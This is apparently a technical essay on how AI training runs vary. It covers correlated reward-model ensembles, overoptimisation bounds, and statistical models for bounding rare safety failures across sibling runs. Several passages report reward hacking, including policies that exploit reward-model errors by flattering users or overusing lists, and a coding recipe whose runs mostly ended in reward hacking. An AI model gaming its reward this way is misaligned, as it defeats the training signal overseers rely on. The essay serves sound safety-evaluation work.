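Five ensemble members whose errors correlate at 0.6 are equivalent to 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, they are equivalent to 5/1.8, or about 2.8. Adding members soon helps very little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.6, going from five members to 20 raises the effective number only from 1.5 to 1.6, and the limit is about 1.7. A developer then gains more from making the members less similar than from adding more, so using different pretraining runs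 is sometimes worth the cost.

The agreement rates from Eisenstein and colleagues can't directly replace ρ, because ρ describes only the reward models' errors. Two models may also choose the same answer because both are correct.

Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four public reward models had an effective number of independent models of about 1.5, which corresponds to an average error correlation of about 0.56. They measured each error against another reward model, because nobody knows the true quality of the answers. This can make the estimate too low, because whenever the reference model is wrong about an answer, all four members appear to have made the same mistake, which raises their apparent correlation. Two unrelated references would remove the bias, but good ones are hard to find. The two that the researchers compared had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and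 −0.21 on open-ended requests.

More elaborate combination rules did not help in their experiment. A very small model, which solves only 3 percent of such problems, wrote 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems, and five reward models chose among them. Selecting by the plain mean of their scores gave a correct answer for 10 percent of the problems, although about 37 percent had at least one correct candidate. None of the other five rules differed significantly from the mean. The ensemble picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single reward model did on average (95 percent interval 0.3 to 5.8). With so few correct answers, the test could have missed a modest advantage for one of the rules.

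### Why agreement doesn't show that the members are right

A developer might hope to find unreliable scores by looking for answers on which the members disagree. To see when this fails, split each member's error into a part c that all members share and a part uⱼ of its own, and assume that these parts are independent. Then

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

average disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J,

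where disagreement is the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean. The shared part does not appear in the second line. If every member adds 2 points to any answer written as a list, the average is 2 points too high for lists, but the scores are no further apart than before. Disagreement can also be high when the average is accurate, because large individual errors cancel.

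No statistic computed only from the scores of an ensemble's members can detect an error that all the members share. Suppose all five reward models in an ensemble score a list 2 points higher than a paragraph. Either the list is 2 points better, or the two are equally good and all five models are wrong by 2 points. The scores are the same in both cases, so only outside evidence can distinguish them, such as a careful human judgement or a program that checks the answer.

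Errors shared by all members of an ensemble also limit the rules that penalise disagreement. Coste and colleagues found that, with reversed labels, disagreement within the ensemble grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained against the mean reward, but only about 20 percent when they penalised variance. The penalty therefore kept the policy away from answers that only some members overrated, but could not do so when all of them overrated an answer.

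### How the number of candidates enlarges the error

Afrin and Shihab also bound how far the ensemble can overrate the answer it selects. Let K be the number of candidates and zₖ the ensemble's average error on candidate k. Assume that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve with variance v. For any positive number t,

E[max zₖ] ≤ (1/t) × ln(Σ E[exp(t zₖ)]) ≤ (ln K)/t + tv/2.

The first step holds because the exponential of the largest error cannot exceed the sum of all the exponentials. The second uses the assumption about large errors. The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln K / v), which gives

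E[max zₖ] ≤ √(2v ln K).

The selected answer's error cannot be larger than the largest error among the candidates, so the same bound applies to it. On average, the selected answer is worse than the best candidate by at most twice the bound. An error shared by every answer to a request changes the scores but does not affect the choice.

Because of the logarithm, the bound grows slowly with the number of candidates. It is about 2.4 standard deviations of the ensemble's error for 16 candidates, 2.9 for 64 and 4.3 for 12,500. An ensemble can choose from more candidates than a single reward model without raising the bound. A single model choosing from 16 candidates has the same bound as a five-member ensemble choosing from 59 if the members' errors correlate at 0.6, or from about 2,200 if they correlate at 0.2.

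These figures apply to selecting among answers that the policy already writes. Reinforcement learning changes the policy in response to the scores, so v may grow during training. Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to searches that react to earlier scores, but only if the errors stay centred and equally limited at every step. They say this condition can fail when a policy is trained against the ensemble, the setting in which Eisenstein and colleagues found the most serious faults.

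### Later work on repeated reward models

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models based on Google's Gemma-2B-IT with the same data, settings and number of epochs. The models gave widely different scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. The effect on policies is more informative, because a difference in scores for a single answer could come from the arbitrary constant in each model's scores.

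The researchers used the ten reward models as an ensemble and trained 80 small GPT-2 policies against their mean score. A larger reward model scored 29 percent of these policies no higher than the model they started from. The policies' scores averaged 0.31 with a standard deviation of about 0.28, so a developer who trained only one could easily have misjudged the method. Some of that spread may be measurement noise, because the researchers scored each policy on a sample of its answers.

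They trained another 80 policies with a KL penalty that was larger for answers on which the ten reward models disagreed. Only 5 percent of these ended no better than the starting policy, and the standard deviation fell to about 0.11, while the average score was statistically the same. Penalising disagreement can therefore make repeated policy training more predictable. But the theory behind the method assumes that the reward models are right on average about every answer, which rules out errors that the models share.

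*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports widely varying outcomes from best-of-n selection. The researchers trained reward models with four seeds on datasets that differed in size and label noise. In some cases the true reward fell as soon as they selected among more than one answer. In others it stayed flat or fell at first, then rose suddenly with many candidates. Overoptimisation was more pronounced with less data and noisier labels, so the seed explains only part of the variation.

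Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of the base model rather than the seed in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They studied ten leading public reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Their prompts asked for a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is, and they scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a possible reply. Reward models based on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement and independence, and those based on Gemma to words about love and relationships. In one pair that the same developer trained on the same preference data, the top answers were variations of "Freedom" for the Llama model and "Love" for the Gemma model.

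Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the pretrained models' word probabilities. They also trained new reward models on both base models with identical data and settings, and the difference persisted through a surprisingly large amount of preference training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models tend to rank answers from their own base model, or a related one, slightly higher than other reward models do.

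Llama and Gemma differ in much more than seed, so these results do not measure seed-to-seed variation. They do help explain why Eisenstein and colleagues found more variety among reward models from different pretraining runs than among those from the same run. Training on preference data corrects only part of what a reward model inherits from pretraining, and reward models built on the same base model share the rest.

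### A new reward model for the same policy

Suppose a developer retrains the reward model with a new seed and then trains the same starting policy against it. The new reward model predicts raters' choices as well as the old one, but it overrates somewhat different answers, and the policy learns to write those. One assistant might come to answer everything in lists, while another flatters the user. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, only three of the five reward models raised the share of lists to about half, so even a fault that their ensemble shared varied in strength from seed to seed.

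To measure this variation, the developer has to repeat the training of the reward model as well as that of the policy. Take three reward models and two policies trained against each, with these invented failure rates in percent:

| | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reward model 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Reward model 3 | 4 | 4 |

A developer who reuses reward model 1 for every repeat sees rates of 2 and 3 percent and concludes that siblings hardly differ. This misses most of the variation, which is between the reward models. Policies can also differ when the reward stays fixed. Banerjee and colleagues' 80 policies did, and in *hacktrace* (2026), seven of ten runs of one coding recipe ended in reward hacking, two collapsed and one stayed honest. But Coste and colleagues saw so little variation between reinforcement-learning seeds that they used a single seed for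 most of their comparisons. A low spread in one set-up therefore does not guarantee a low spread in another.

These experiments measured the quality of summaries and replies, not refusals or harmful answers, so the size of the effect on a safety score is unknown. It could be large if the preference data contains few harmful requests, because the reward model's scores for borderline answers would then depend more on its pretrained weights and its seed.

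A developer can look for such faults by scoring the new policy's answers with a reward model not used in its training, preferably one from another pretraining run. Researchers who work with models of that size can use the 15 pretrained T5 models that Eisenstein and colleagues have released instead of pretraining their own. If scores from the second reward model rise much less than scores from the first, the policy has probably exploited errors specific to one seed. To find errors that both reward models share, the developer can compare simple features of the answers, such as their length or how often they contain lists, with those of the answers that raters preferred, and have people read a sample.

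## Estimating rare failure rates across runs

If developers sample 30,000 answers from an assistant and find no harmful ones, they commonly report a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence. That bound is correct for the weights they tested, but a retrained assistant has its own failure rate. The bound on the average rate over all the runs a training recipe could produce may be several times higher, or even more than sixty times higher.

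### The rule of three

If each answer fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−np) when p is small. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5 percent of the time:

exp(−np) = 0.05, so p = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a model produces 30,000 answers without a failure, the *rule of three* gives an upper limit of 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000, on its failure rate. A model that fails more often than that would show at least one failure in more than 95 percent of such tests.

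Repeated answers to one prompt carry less information than answers to different prompts, so the rule can set too low a bound for new prompts. Suppose the 30,000 answers are 20 answers to each of 1,500 prompts, and each prompt either always fails or never does. The bound still holds for those 1,500 prompts, but the bound for similar prompts outside the test is 3/1,500, or 20 in 10,000.

All 30,000 answers also come from one set of weights, so a developer making a claim about the training recipe has tested only one of its possible runs.

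### Giving each run its own failure rate

A two-level model describes failures across runs. Each training run r has its own true failure rate θᵣ, which varies around the recipe's mean rate μ. Each answer from that run fails with probability θᵣ.

If θᵣ follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, the number of failures follows a *beta-binomial* distribution. With parameters α and β, the chance of k failures in n answers is

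P(k) = C(n, k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n and B is the beta function. The mean rate is μ = α/(α + β), and the variance of the number of failures is

nμ(1 − μ) × [1 + (n − 1)/(α + β + 1)].

The part before the brackets is the ordinary binomial variance, and the part in brackets is the factor by which differences between runs increase it. For example, with α = 0.5, α + β = 5,000 and 30,000 answers per run, the mean is 3 failures and the variance is about 21, seven times the binomial figure.

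*Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek) uses the beta-binomial to model repeated tests of AI agents, whose scores often vary more than the binomial allows. The beta-binomial fitted the results of two benchmarks markedly better than the binomial did. Because the paper models repeated testing, a developer who applies the beta-binomial to siblings should first check how much the score of one fixed checkpoint varies.

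When failures are rare, the number of failures in one run approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean nθᵣ, and the beta distribution is close to a simpler gamma distribution with mean μ and shape a = α. The standard deviation of the runs' failure rates, divided by their mean, is 1/√a, so a small a means that sibling runs differ a lot.

The gamma density is proportional to θ^(a−1) × exp(−aθ/μ). To find the chance of a clean test, multiply the density by exp(−nθ) and add up over all possible rates. The multiplication only changes a/μ in the exponent to a/μ + n, so the result is a ratio of two known constants:

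P(no failures) = [(a/μ) / (a/μ + n)]^a = (1 + nμ/a)^(−a).

As a grows, the siblings become identical, the formula approaches exp(−nμ), and the rule of three applies again. The table shows how much the runs differ at three values of a, with percentiles given as multiples of the recipe's mean rate.

| a | Relative spread, 1/√a | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 1.83 |
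| 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.004 | 0.45 | 3.84 |

At a = 0.5, one run in 20 fails less than 1/200 as often as the average. A developer who happens to test such a run will see few or no failures, even if the recipe usually produces much worse models.

### The 30,000 answers again

Setting the chance of a clean test to 0.05 gives the upper bound on the recipe's mean rate:

μ = (a/n) × (20^(1/a) − 1).

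For a = 1 this is 19/30,000, or 6.3 in 10,000. For a = 0.5 it is 0.5 × (400 − 1)/30,000, or 66.5 in 10,000.

If the developer instead spreads the same n answers evenly over R sibling runs and all of them are clean, the chance of that result is

[1 + (n/R)μ/a]^(−aR) = [1 + nμ/(aR)]^(−aR).

This is the one-run formula with aR in place of a, so ten runs at a = 0.5 give the same bound as one run at a = 5. The table gives the bound in failures per 10,000 answers, always with 30,000 clean answers in total.

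| a | One run | Three runs | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 66.5 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | none | 29 | 2.3 |

"None" means the formula gives a rate above 100 percent. The number of answers is the same in every cell, so the whole improvement from left to right comes from testing more runs. Training those runs costs money, and how to divide a budget between runs and answers is a separate problem.

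Sampling more answers from the single run also lowers the bound, but at a = 0.5 the developer would need about 2 million clean answers to lower it to 1 in 10,000. Even that figure assumes the gamma curve is accurate for the best few percent of runs, which probably nobody has checked.

The bounds apply to the mean failure rate across runs, and an individual run can be worse. If the true mean is 1.4 in 10,000 and a is 0.5, one run in 20 has a failure rate above 5 in 10,000.

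### Which values of a are plausible

None of the repeated-run experiments described so far measured failures as rare as 1 in 10,000. As a starting point, Chang and colleagues' models had judged non-refusal rates that averaged about 53 percent, with a typical spread within a recipe of 3.4 points, or about 0.14 in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If the log-odds of rare failures varied by the same amount, the relative spread in their rates would be about 14 percent, a would be about 50, and one run would be nearly as informative as ten.

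That is probably too optimistic, because differences between runs on individual prompts can cancel out in an average over thousands of prompts. Rare failures may come from only a few prompts, so less cancels out. Suppose a new run typically multiplies or divides the failure rate on each prompt by about 4.5, independently of the other prompts (the natural logarithm of each rate has a standard deviation of 1.5). Then a is about 118 if a thousand prompts contribute equally to the failures, but only about 1.2 if ten do.

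### A logistic model with prompts and runs

The gamma-Poisson model uses only the number of failures in each run. A *logistic random-effects model* also uses the prompts, so it can distinguish a run that was worse across all prompts from one that failed on a single unusual request. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) provide a useful template in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* They trained small language models first on one language and then on English, to test whether evidence about grammatical structure in the first language carries over. They used three seeds for each of 24 combinations of language and training condition, making 72 runs.

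For each pair of sentences in the test, they recorded whether a model preferred the grammatical one. Their statistical model says that the log-odds of a correct choice are

m_c + uᵢ + vᵣ,

where m_c is the average for training condition c, uᵢ is how easy sentence pair i is, and vᵣ is how much better or worse run r is than other runs of its condition. The u and v terms are *random effects*. The model treats each as a draw from a bell curve centred on zero and estimates the widths of the two curves, σ_item and σ_run. Without vᵣ, the 50,400 sentence pairs in the larger test would count as 50,400 independent pieces of evidence about a training condition, although only three runs produced them.

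Yamaguchi and colleagues do not report σ_run, but we can estimate it from their intervals. The difference between two conditions with three runs each has a standard error of about σ_run × √(2/3). For English followed by English, the 95 percent interval for that difference was 0.289 to 0.489, which gives a standard error of about 0.051 and a σ_run of about 0.06. Near 50 percent accuracy, this is about 1.5 percentage points. They measured grammar in small models, so this estimate is no guide to how much refusals vary.

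To adapt the template to safety tests, a developer would replace "correct" with "failed" and sentence pairs with prompts. One more term is necessary:

log-odds of failure = m_c + uᵢ + vᵣ + wᵢᵣ.

The term wᵢᵣ allows run r to do unusually badly on prompt i in particular. Without it, the model implies that the same prompts are hardest for every sibling, which contradicts Chang and colleagues' finding that a new pretraining run changed which jailbreaks worked.

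Estimating wᵢᵣ requires several answers to each prompt from each run. With only one answer, a failure could mean that the run tends to fail on that prompt or that it failed by chance. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. They rarely had repeated test results for AI agents with the same combination of task, model and *scaffold* (the software that lets a model use tools), so they could not separate the interaction among all three from random variation in the outcome.

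When failures are rare, log-odds are almost the same as the logarithm of the rate, so vᵣ multiplies a run's failure rate by exp(vᵣ). Ignoring wᵢᵣ, the matching gamma shape is

a = 1/(exp(σ_run²) − 1).

A σ_run of 0.43 corresponds to a = 5, a σ_run of 0.83 to a = 1, and a σ_run of 1.05 to a = 0.5.

A developer who reports a rate from this model has to average over the random effects. Converting m_c alone back into a rate gives the rate for a typical prompt in a typical run, which is lower than the mean rate because the worst prompts contribute most of the failures. If the prompts' log-odds have a standard deviation of 2 and failures remain rare, the mean rate is exp(2²/2), or about 7.4, times the typical rate.

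### Whether existing software has a level for runs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has released software for this kind of analysis. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes five levels of data (repeated attempts, test items, subdomains, domains and language models) but no level for training runs. The examples include comparisons of finished products such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each a single set of weights.

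HiBayES lets users specify their own statistical models, so a developer could add the missing level. Siblings would take the place of the language models, and recipes would form a level above them. Entering siblings as unrelated models would lose the information that they share a recipe.

Other recent statistical models of test scores also analyse finished checkpoints without estimating the variation between training runs. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of model, benchmark and language for seven open models, and Hardy and colleagues separate those of model, task, benchmark and scaffold. Hardy and colleagues' main result is that, in agent tests with few scaffolds, even infinitely many extra tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Extra tasks don't average out the differences between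 scaffolds, just as extra answers from one checkpoint don't average out the differences between training runs.

### Few runs leave the decision to the prior

The bound depends heavily on a, which is hard to estimate from a few runs. Suppose a developer knew the exact failure rates of three siblings, and the logarithms of those rates had a standard deviation of 0.5. If such logarithms are normally distributed, the 95 percent interval for the true standard deviation is 0.26 to 3.1. At 0.26, a is 14. At 3.1, a is practically zero, and a test of one run would put no limit on the recipe's mean rate. With ten runs and the same observed standard deviation, the interval is 0.34 to 0.91, which corresponds to values of a from 8 down to 0.8. In practice the developer has only estimates of the rates, so the uncertainty is greater.

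A Bayesian analysis combines the data with a *prior*, a distribution that describes which values seemed plausible before the test. When the data say little about a, the prior largely determines the result. Suppose the developer considers only two possibilities, a = 5 and a = 0.5, and has 30,000 clean answers from one run. Averaging the chance of a clean test over the two gives these bounds on the mean rate:

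| Prior probability that a = 0.5 | Upper bound per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | 1.4 |
| 10 percent | 1.9 |
| 50 percent | 16.5 |
| 100 percent | 66.5 |

If two developers see no failures in the same test, but one thinks large differences between training runs are unlikely and the other gives them a 50% chance, their bounds on the failure rate will differ almost ninefold.

Default settings can make this choice without anyone noticing. Yamaguchi and colleagues use a half-normal prior with scale 0.5 for σ_run, which means that they take the positive half of a bell curve with that standard deviation. Luettgau and colleagues use half-normal priors for differences between language models, with a scale of 0.1 in one example and 1 in another. If a developer used each of these for sibling runs and rare failures, the prior chance of large differences would be:

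| Scale of the prior on σ_run | a is 5 or less | a is 1 or less | a is 0.5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | under 0.01 percent | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.5 | 39 percent | 10 percent | 4 percent |
| 1 | 67 percent | 41 percent | 29 percent |

The narrowest prior almost rules out the cases in which one run is misleading. The beta-binomial example in HiBayES would err in the other direction. It sets α = μφ and gives φ a prior with a mean of 10. For a mean failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a φ of 10 makes α equal to 0.001. Under that model, more than 99 percent of runs would show no failures in 30,000 answers, while the rest would fail often. The original analyses concern grammar and capability scores near the middle of the scale, with far more data, so these priors are not a fault there, but a developer who borrows the code for rare failures has to choose new ones.

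Similarly, Hardy and colleagues use priors because variance estimates become unstable when nearly all scores are close to 0 or 100 percent. They also warn that when the data barely support a comparison, a prior can produce an estimate but cannot supply the missing evidence. The honest report for a developer with three runs is therefore a short table of bounds for several values of a, with the preferred value marked and justified.

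Past recipes can supply some of that reason. Yamaguchi and colleagues have only three runs per condition, but they assume that σ_run is the same in all 24 conditions. This gives them 48 independent comparisons, enough to estimate σ_run to within roughly 25%. A developer who has trained many earlier recipes three times each could pool those runs in the same way. However, the pooled estimate will be wrong for some recipes if their spreads differ. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, it would have been too low for RepNoise, whose results varied widely between runs, and too high for BECON, whose results varied little.

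### When every run is clean

Clean runs provide almost no information about how much runs differ. If ten sibling runs each give 3,000 clean answers, a low enough mean failure rate makes that result likely for any value of a, so the data do not favour one value over another. If the mean rate is held fixed, clean results are more likely when a is small, meaning that runs differ widely. With a mean of 2 failures in 10,000 answers, the chance of ten clean runs is 0.3 percent at a = 5, 2 percent at a = 0.5 and 14 percent at a = 0.1. When a is small, most failures come from a few bad runs, which the developer can easily miss.

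Bootstrapping does not help either, because every resample of ten clean runs contains no failures and the interval is always zero to zero. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) reports a related weakness in less extreme data. Its estimates from a bootstrap over groups shifted substantially with the amount of data, and its estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to that amount when they came from a hierarchical Bayesian model. But such a model is steadier partly because of its prior, and when every run is clean, its estimate of the failure rate depends almost entirely on that prior.

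The developer can instead estimate the spread on something less rare, such as partial compliance or answers to stronger jailbreaks. If siblings' rates of partial compliance vary by 60 percent, a value of *a* near 3 (1/0.6²) is a reasonable guess for full compliance too, though full compliance may depend on fewer prompts and so vary more.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A test with no failures is still informative if the developer can measure how likely each prompt was to cause one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. If that behaviour is producing a specific harmful sentence, the developer can compute the probability from the model's token probabilities without sampling, even when it is 1 in a billion.

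The method forecasts the riskiest prompt in a large deployment from a small test:

1. Compute the elicitation probability p of each test prompt and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier prompts.
2. Take the ten highest scores and, for each, the share S of test prompts that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line, ln S = d − cψ.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/N to estimate the score of the riskiest prompt among N.

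Extreme value theory explains the straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. The researchers argue that these scores fit the Gumbel shape, which makes ln S linear in ψ.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts asking how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a test of 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 percent of the time. For the riskiest prompt, the average error across all settings was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, and the method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten and underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time. The researchers note that ten prompts is a small sample, so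 the forecast depends on which prompts happen to be in the test.

They checked each forecast against more prompts for the same model, so a good forecast shows that the line extends from 900 prompts to 90,000 for those weights, but not whether a sibling has the same line. Extrapolation can also magnify a small difference between siblings. Suppose the riskiest 1 percent of prompts have elicitation probabilities above 10⁻⁸ in both of two siblings. For the riskiest 0.1 percent, the threshold is 10⁻⁶ in one sibling and 10⁻⁵·⁵ in the other, about three times higher. On the fitted line, each sibling's exponent shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in prompts, so the forecasts for the riskiest prompt among 100,000 are about 4 in 10,000 and 25 in 10,000, a sixfold difference.

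Related methods are also limited to a single, fixed model. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), defines the task as estimating the probability that a given model produces an output with some property, when that probability is too small to find by sampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* compares methods that search for inputs that trigger the rare output with methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations.

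A developer can still use tail extrapolation across runs by repeating it on each sibling with the same prompts. This gives every clean run an estimated failure rate above zero, and the spread of those estimates provides some information about a. But the forecasts have large errors, and using the same prompts removes only part of them. A fivefold difference between two siblings' forecasts could easily come from error in fitting the line.

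### Mixtures of good and bad runs

The gamma distribution has a single peak, which is at zero when the shape parameter *a* is 1 or less. Real runs may instead fall into groups, such as the hacking and honest runs in *hacktrace*.

Suppose a share q of runs is bad and fails at rate b, while the others never fail. The mean rate is qb, and the squared relative spread is (1 − q)/q. If a third of the runs are bad, the squared relative spread is 2, the same as for a gamma distribution with a = 0.5. The two models then have the same mean and spread, but they give very different limits on the mean rate after one clean run. Under the gamma model, 30,000 clean answers from one run limit the mean rate to 66.5 in 10,000 at 95 percent confidence. Under the mixture, two runs in three are clean whatever the value of b, so one clean run puts no limit on the mean rate at that confidence level, no matter how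 many answers are sampled from it.

Ten clean runs of 3,000 answers bring the two models together. The chance of that result under the mixture is

[2/3 + (1/3) × exp(−3,000b)]¹⁰,

which falls to 0.05 when b is 5 in 10,000. The bound on the mean rate is a third of that, or 1.7 in 10,000, close to the 1.4 from the gamma model.

The gamma-Poisson fit can also obscure a group of bad runs after the developer has found one of them. Suppose nine siblings have no failures in 3,000 answers each and the tenth has 30. The gamma-Poisson model fits these counts with a at about 0.02. It then predicts that about 9 percent of runs have failure rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, although none of the ten siblings need be in that range. A mixture in which 10 percent of runs are bad and fail 1 percent of the time fits as well and predicts no runs in between. The difference affects what to do next, because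 a test of a few hundred answers will usually catch a run that fails 1 percent of the time but miss one in the intermediate range.

The beta-binomial can have two peaks, but only at failure rates of 0 and 100 percent, so it cannot describe runs grouped around 0 and 1 percent. Luettgau and colleagues found that it fitted a test of AI agents much better than the binomial did, because the agents tended to pass a task on every attempt or fail it on every attempt. A developer who suspects that runs fall into groups has to fit a mixture explicitly. Ten runs are rarely enough to show which model is right, so the developer also has to publish each run's failure count with the fitted curve.

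If the share of bad runs, q, is unknown, the rule of three applies again, this time to runs instead of answers. When all R runs are clean and each test was long enough to expose a bad run, the 95 percent upper bound on q is 1 − 0.05^(1/R), or roughly 3/R when R is large. The bound is 63 percent for three runs and 26 percent for ten. A developer would need 59 clean runs to show, at the same confidence level, that fewer than 1 run in 20 is bad.

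## Choosing how many runs to train and how many answers to sample

A developer measuring a recipe has to divide the budget between training more runs and sampling more answers from each. The best split depends on the aim. A handful of runs may be enough to estimate the recipe's average failure rate, but comparing two similar recipes or looking for occasional bad runs can take dozens.

### Estimating the average failure rate

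Suppose the developer trains R runs and samples n answers from each. Let σ_b² be the between-run variance and σ_w² the variance of a single answer within a run, which is p(100 − p) squared points at a failure rate of p percent. If the answers are independent, the variance of the estimated average is

(σ_b² + σ_w²/n)/R.

Training more runs shrinks the whole expression, while sampling more answers from each run shrinks only the measurement noise, σ_w²/n.

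If a run costs C and an answer costs c, a budget B pays for R = B/(C + cn) runs. Substituting this for R shows that the variance is 1/B times

(σ_b² + σ_w²/n)(C + cn) = σ_b²C + σ_w²c + σ_b²cn + σ_w²C/n.

Only the last two terms depend on n. One grows with n and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

n = √[(C/c) × (σ_w²/σ_b²)].

The budget doesn't appear in this formula, so a developer with more money should train more runs and keep n the same. *The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to automated research and traces it to the statistician William Cochran.

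Take the invented recipe from earlier with a mean failure rate of 5 percent and a between-run standard deviation of 2.1 points, and suppose that a run costs as much as a million answers. Then σ_w² is 475, σ_b² is 4.41, and the best n is about 10,000. The table shows what it costs to estimate the average with a standard error of 1 point. (The numbers of runs are not rounded up.)

| Answers per run | Runs | Total cost, in millions of answers |
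|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 100,000 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.4 | 8.8 |

Sampling ten times the best number of answers per run (n), or a tenth of it, adds less than 10 percent to the cost. Cost also changes little near the best number in medical studies that take several measurements from each patient. In a worked example in *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency*, a study costs 8,640 units with three measurements per patient, 8,400 with four and 8,580 with five.

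Sampling more answers does not make up for training too few runs. Five runs with 10,000 answers each give a standard error of about 0.9 points. If the developer spends the same budget on one run and 4 million answers, the standard error is 2.1 points, and sampling more answers will not lower it.

Planners of medical trials face this problem when they assign whole clinics to a treatment, because patients at one clinic resemble one another. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015) gives the standard correction, which divides the number of patients per clinic, n, by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between clinics. For the recipe in the example, where runs take the place of clinics, ρ is about 0.009. 10,000 answers from one run therefore estimate the recipe's average only as precisely as 107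 answers that each come from a different run, and sampling more answers from that run could raise this number to at most 108.

The best n is proportional to the square root of the ratio between the compute needed for a run and the compute needed for an answer. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, used 256 A100 GPUs for about 60 hours to pretrain each of their ten 7-billion-parameter models, or about 15,300 GPU-hours per model. Testing a model on 13 benchmarks, with about 60,000 questions in total, took 28 GPU-hours. A run therefore took as much compute as roughly 33 million answers, many of them to multiple-choice questions, and at that ratio the best n in the example would be about 60,000. If a fine-tuning run takes only as much compute as 10,000 answers, the best n is about 1,000.

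The formula also leaves out the choice of prompts. If every run answers the same prompts, training more runs does not average out the luck of having picked easy or difficult ones. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares two small game-playing agents over 30 training seeds each, separates the effects of seeds, game maps, combinations of the two, and repeated attempts. With prompts in place of maps, and m prompts answered k times by each of R runs, the variance of the average is

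σ²_run/R + σ²_prompt/m + σ²_run×prompt/(Rm) + σ²_noise/(Rmk).

Only more prompts can reduce the term σ²_prompt/m. A developer who makes a claim about one fixed list of prompts can drop it.

### When the between-run variance is unknown

The developer needs to know σ_b to plan the number of runs, but can only estimate it by training some. The example's estimate of 2.1 points came from five runs and had a 95 percent interval of about 1.2 to 6.4 points. To get a standard error of 1 point, the developer needs two runs if σ_b is 1.2 and more than 40 if it is 6.4. Over the same range, the best number of answers per run falls from about 18,000 to 3,400, which hardly affects the cost.

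*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from six training runs of a speech-recognition model. Its table of how many seeds are needed is accurate only to an order of magnitude, and an entry of 94 seeds means "more than anyone will train". The number needed also changed by more than a factor of two with the amount of training data, so a developer should be wary of using a variance estimated in another setting.

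A cautious developer can plan for the largest plausible variance, as *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* does for medical studies. Rutterford and colleagues warn that this can make a trial unnecessarily large. They also describe an internal pilot, which suits training runs well. The developer trains a few runs, uses them to estimate the variance and decide how many more to train, and keeps them in the final analysis.

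Pooling runs across recipes, as Yamaguchi and colleagues did, can work with as few as two seeds per recipe. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) compares 16 configurations of a small language model, 15 of them trained with two seeds and one with five. Each pair of seeds contributes one independent comparison and the group of five contributes four, giving 19, enough to place the true standard deviation between about 0.8 and 1.5 times the estimate. The pooled estimate for the training loss was 0.0036. A method that needs only one seed per configuration, because it assumes most design changes have no effect, had given 0.0102, nearly three times as much.

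### Comparing two recipes

Rutterford and colleagues also give a formula for comparing two groups of clinics, which works equally well for two recipes. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of Δ points at the usual 5 percent significance level, the developer needs about

R = 15.7 × (σ_b² + σ_w²/n)/Δ²

runs of each recipe. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds in reinforcement learning, which means 16 runs of each recipe to detect a gain of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. With the 2.1 points in the example, detecting a difference of 2 points in the failure rate takes 18 runs of each recipe.

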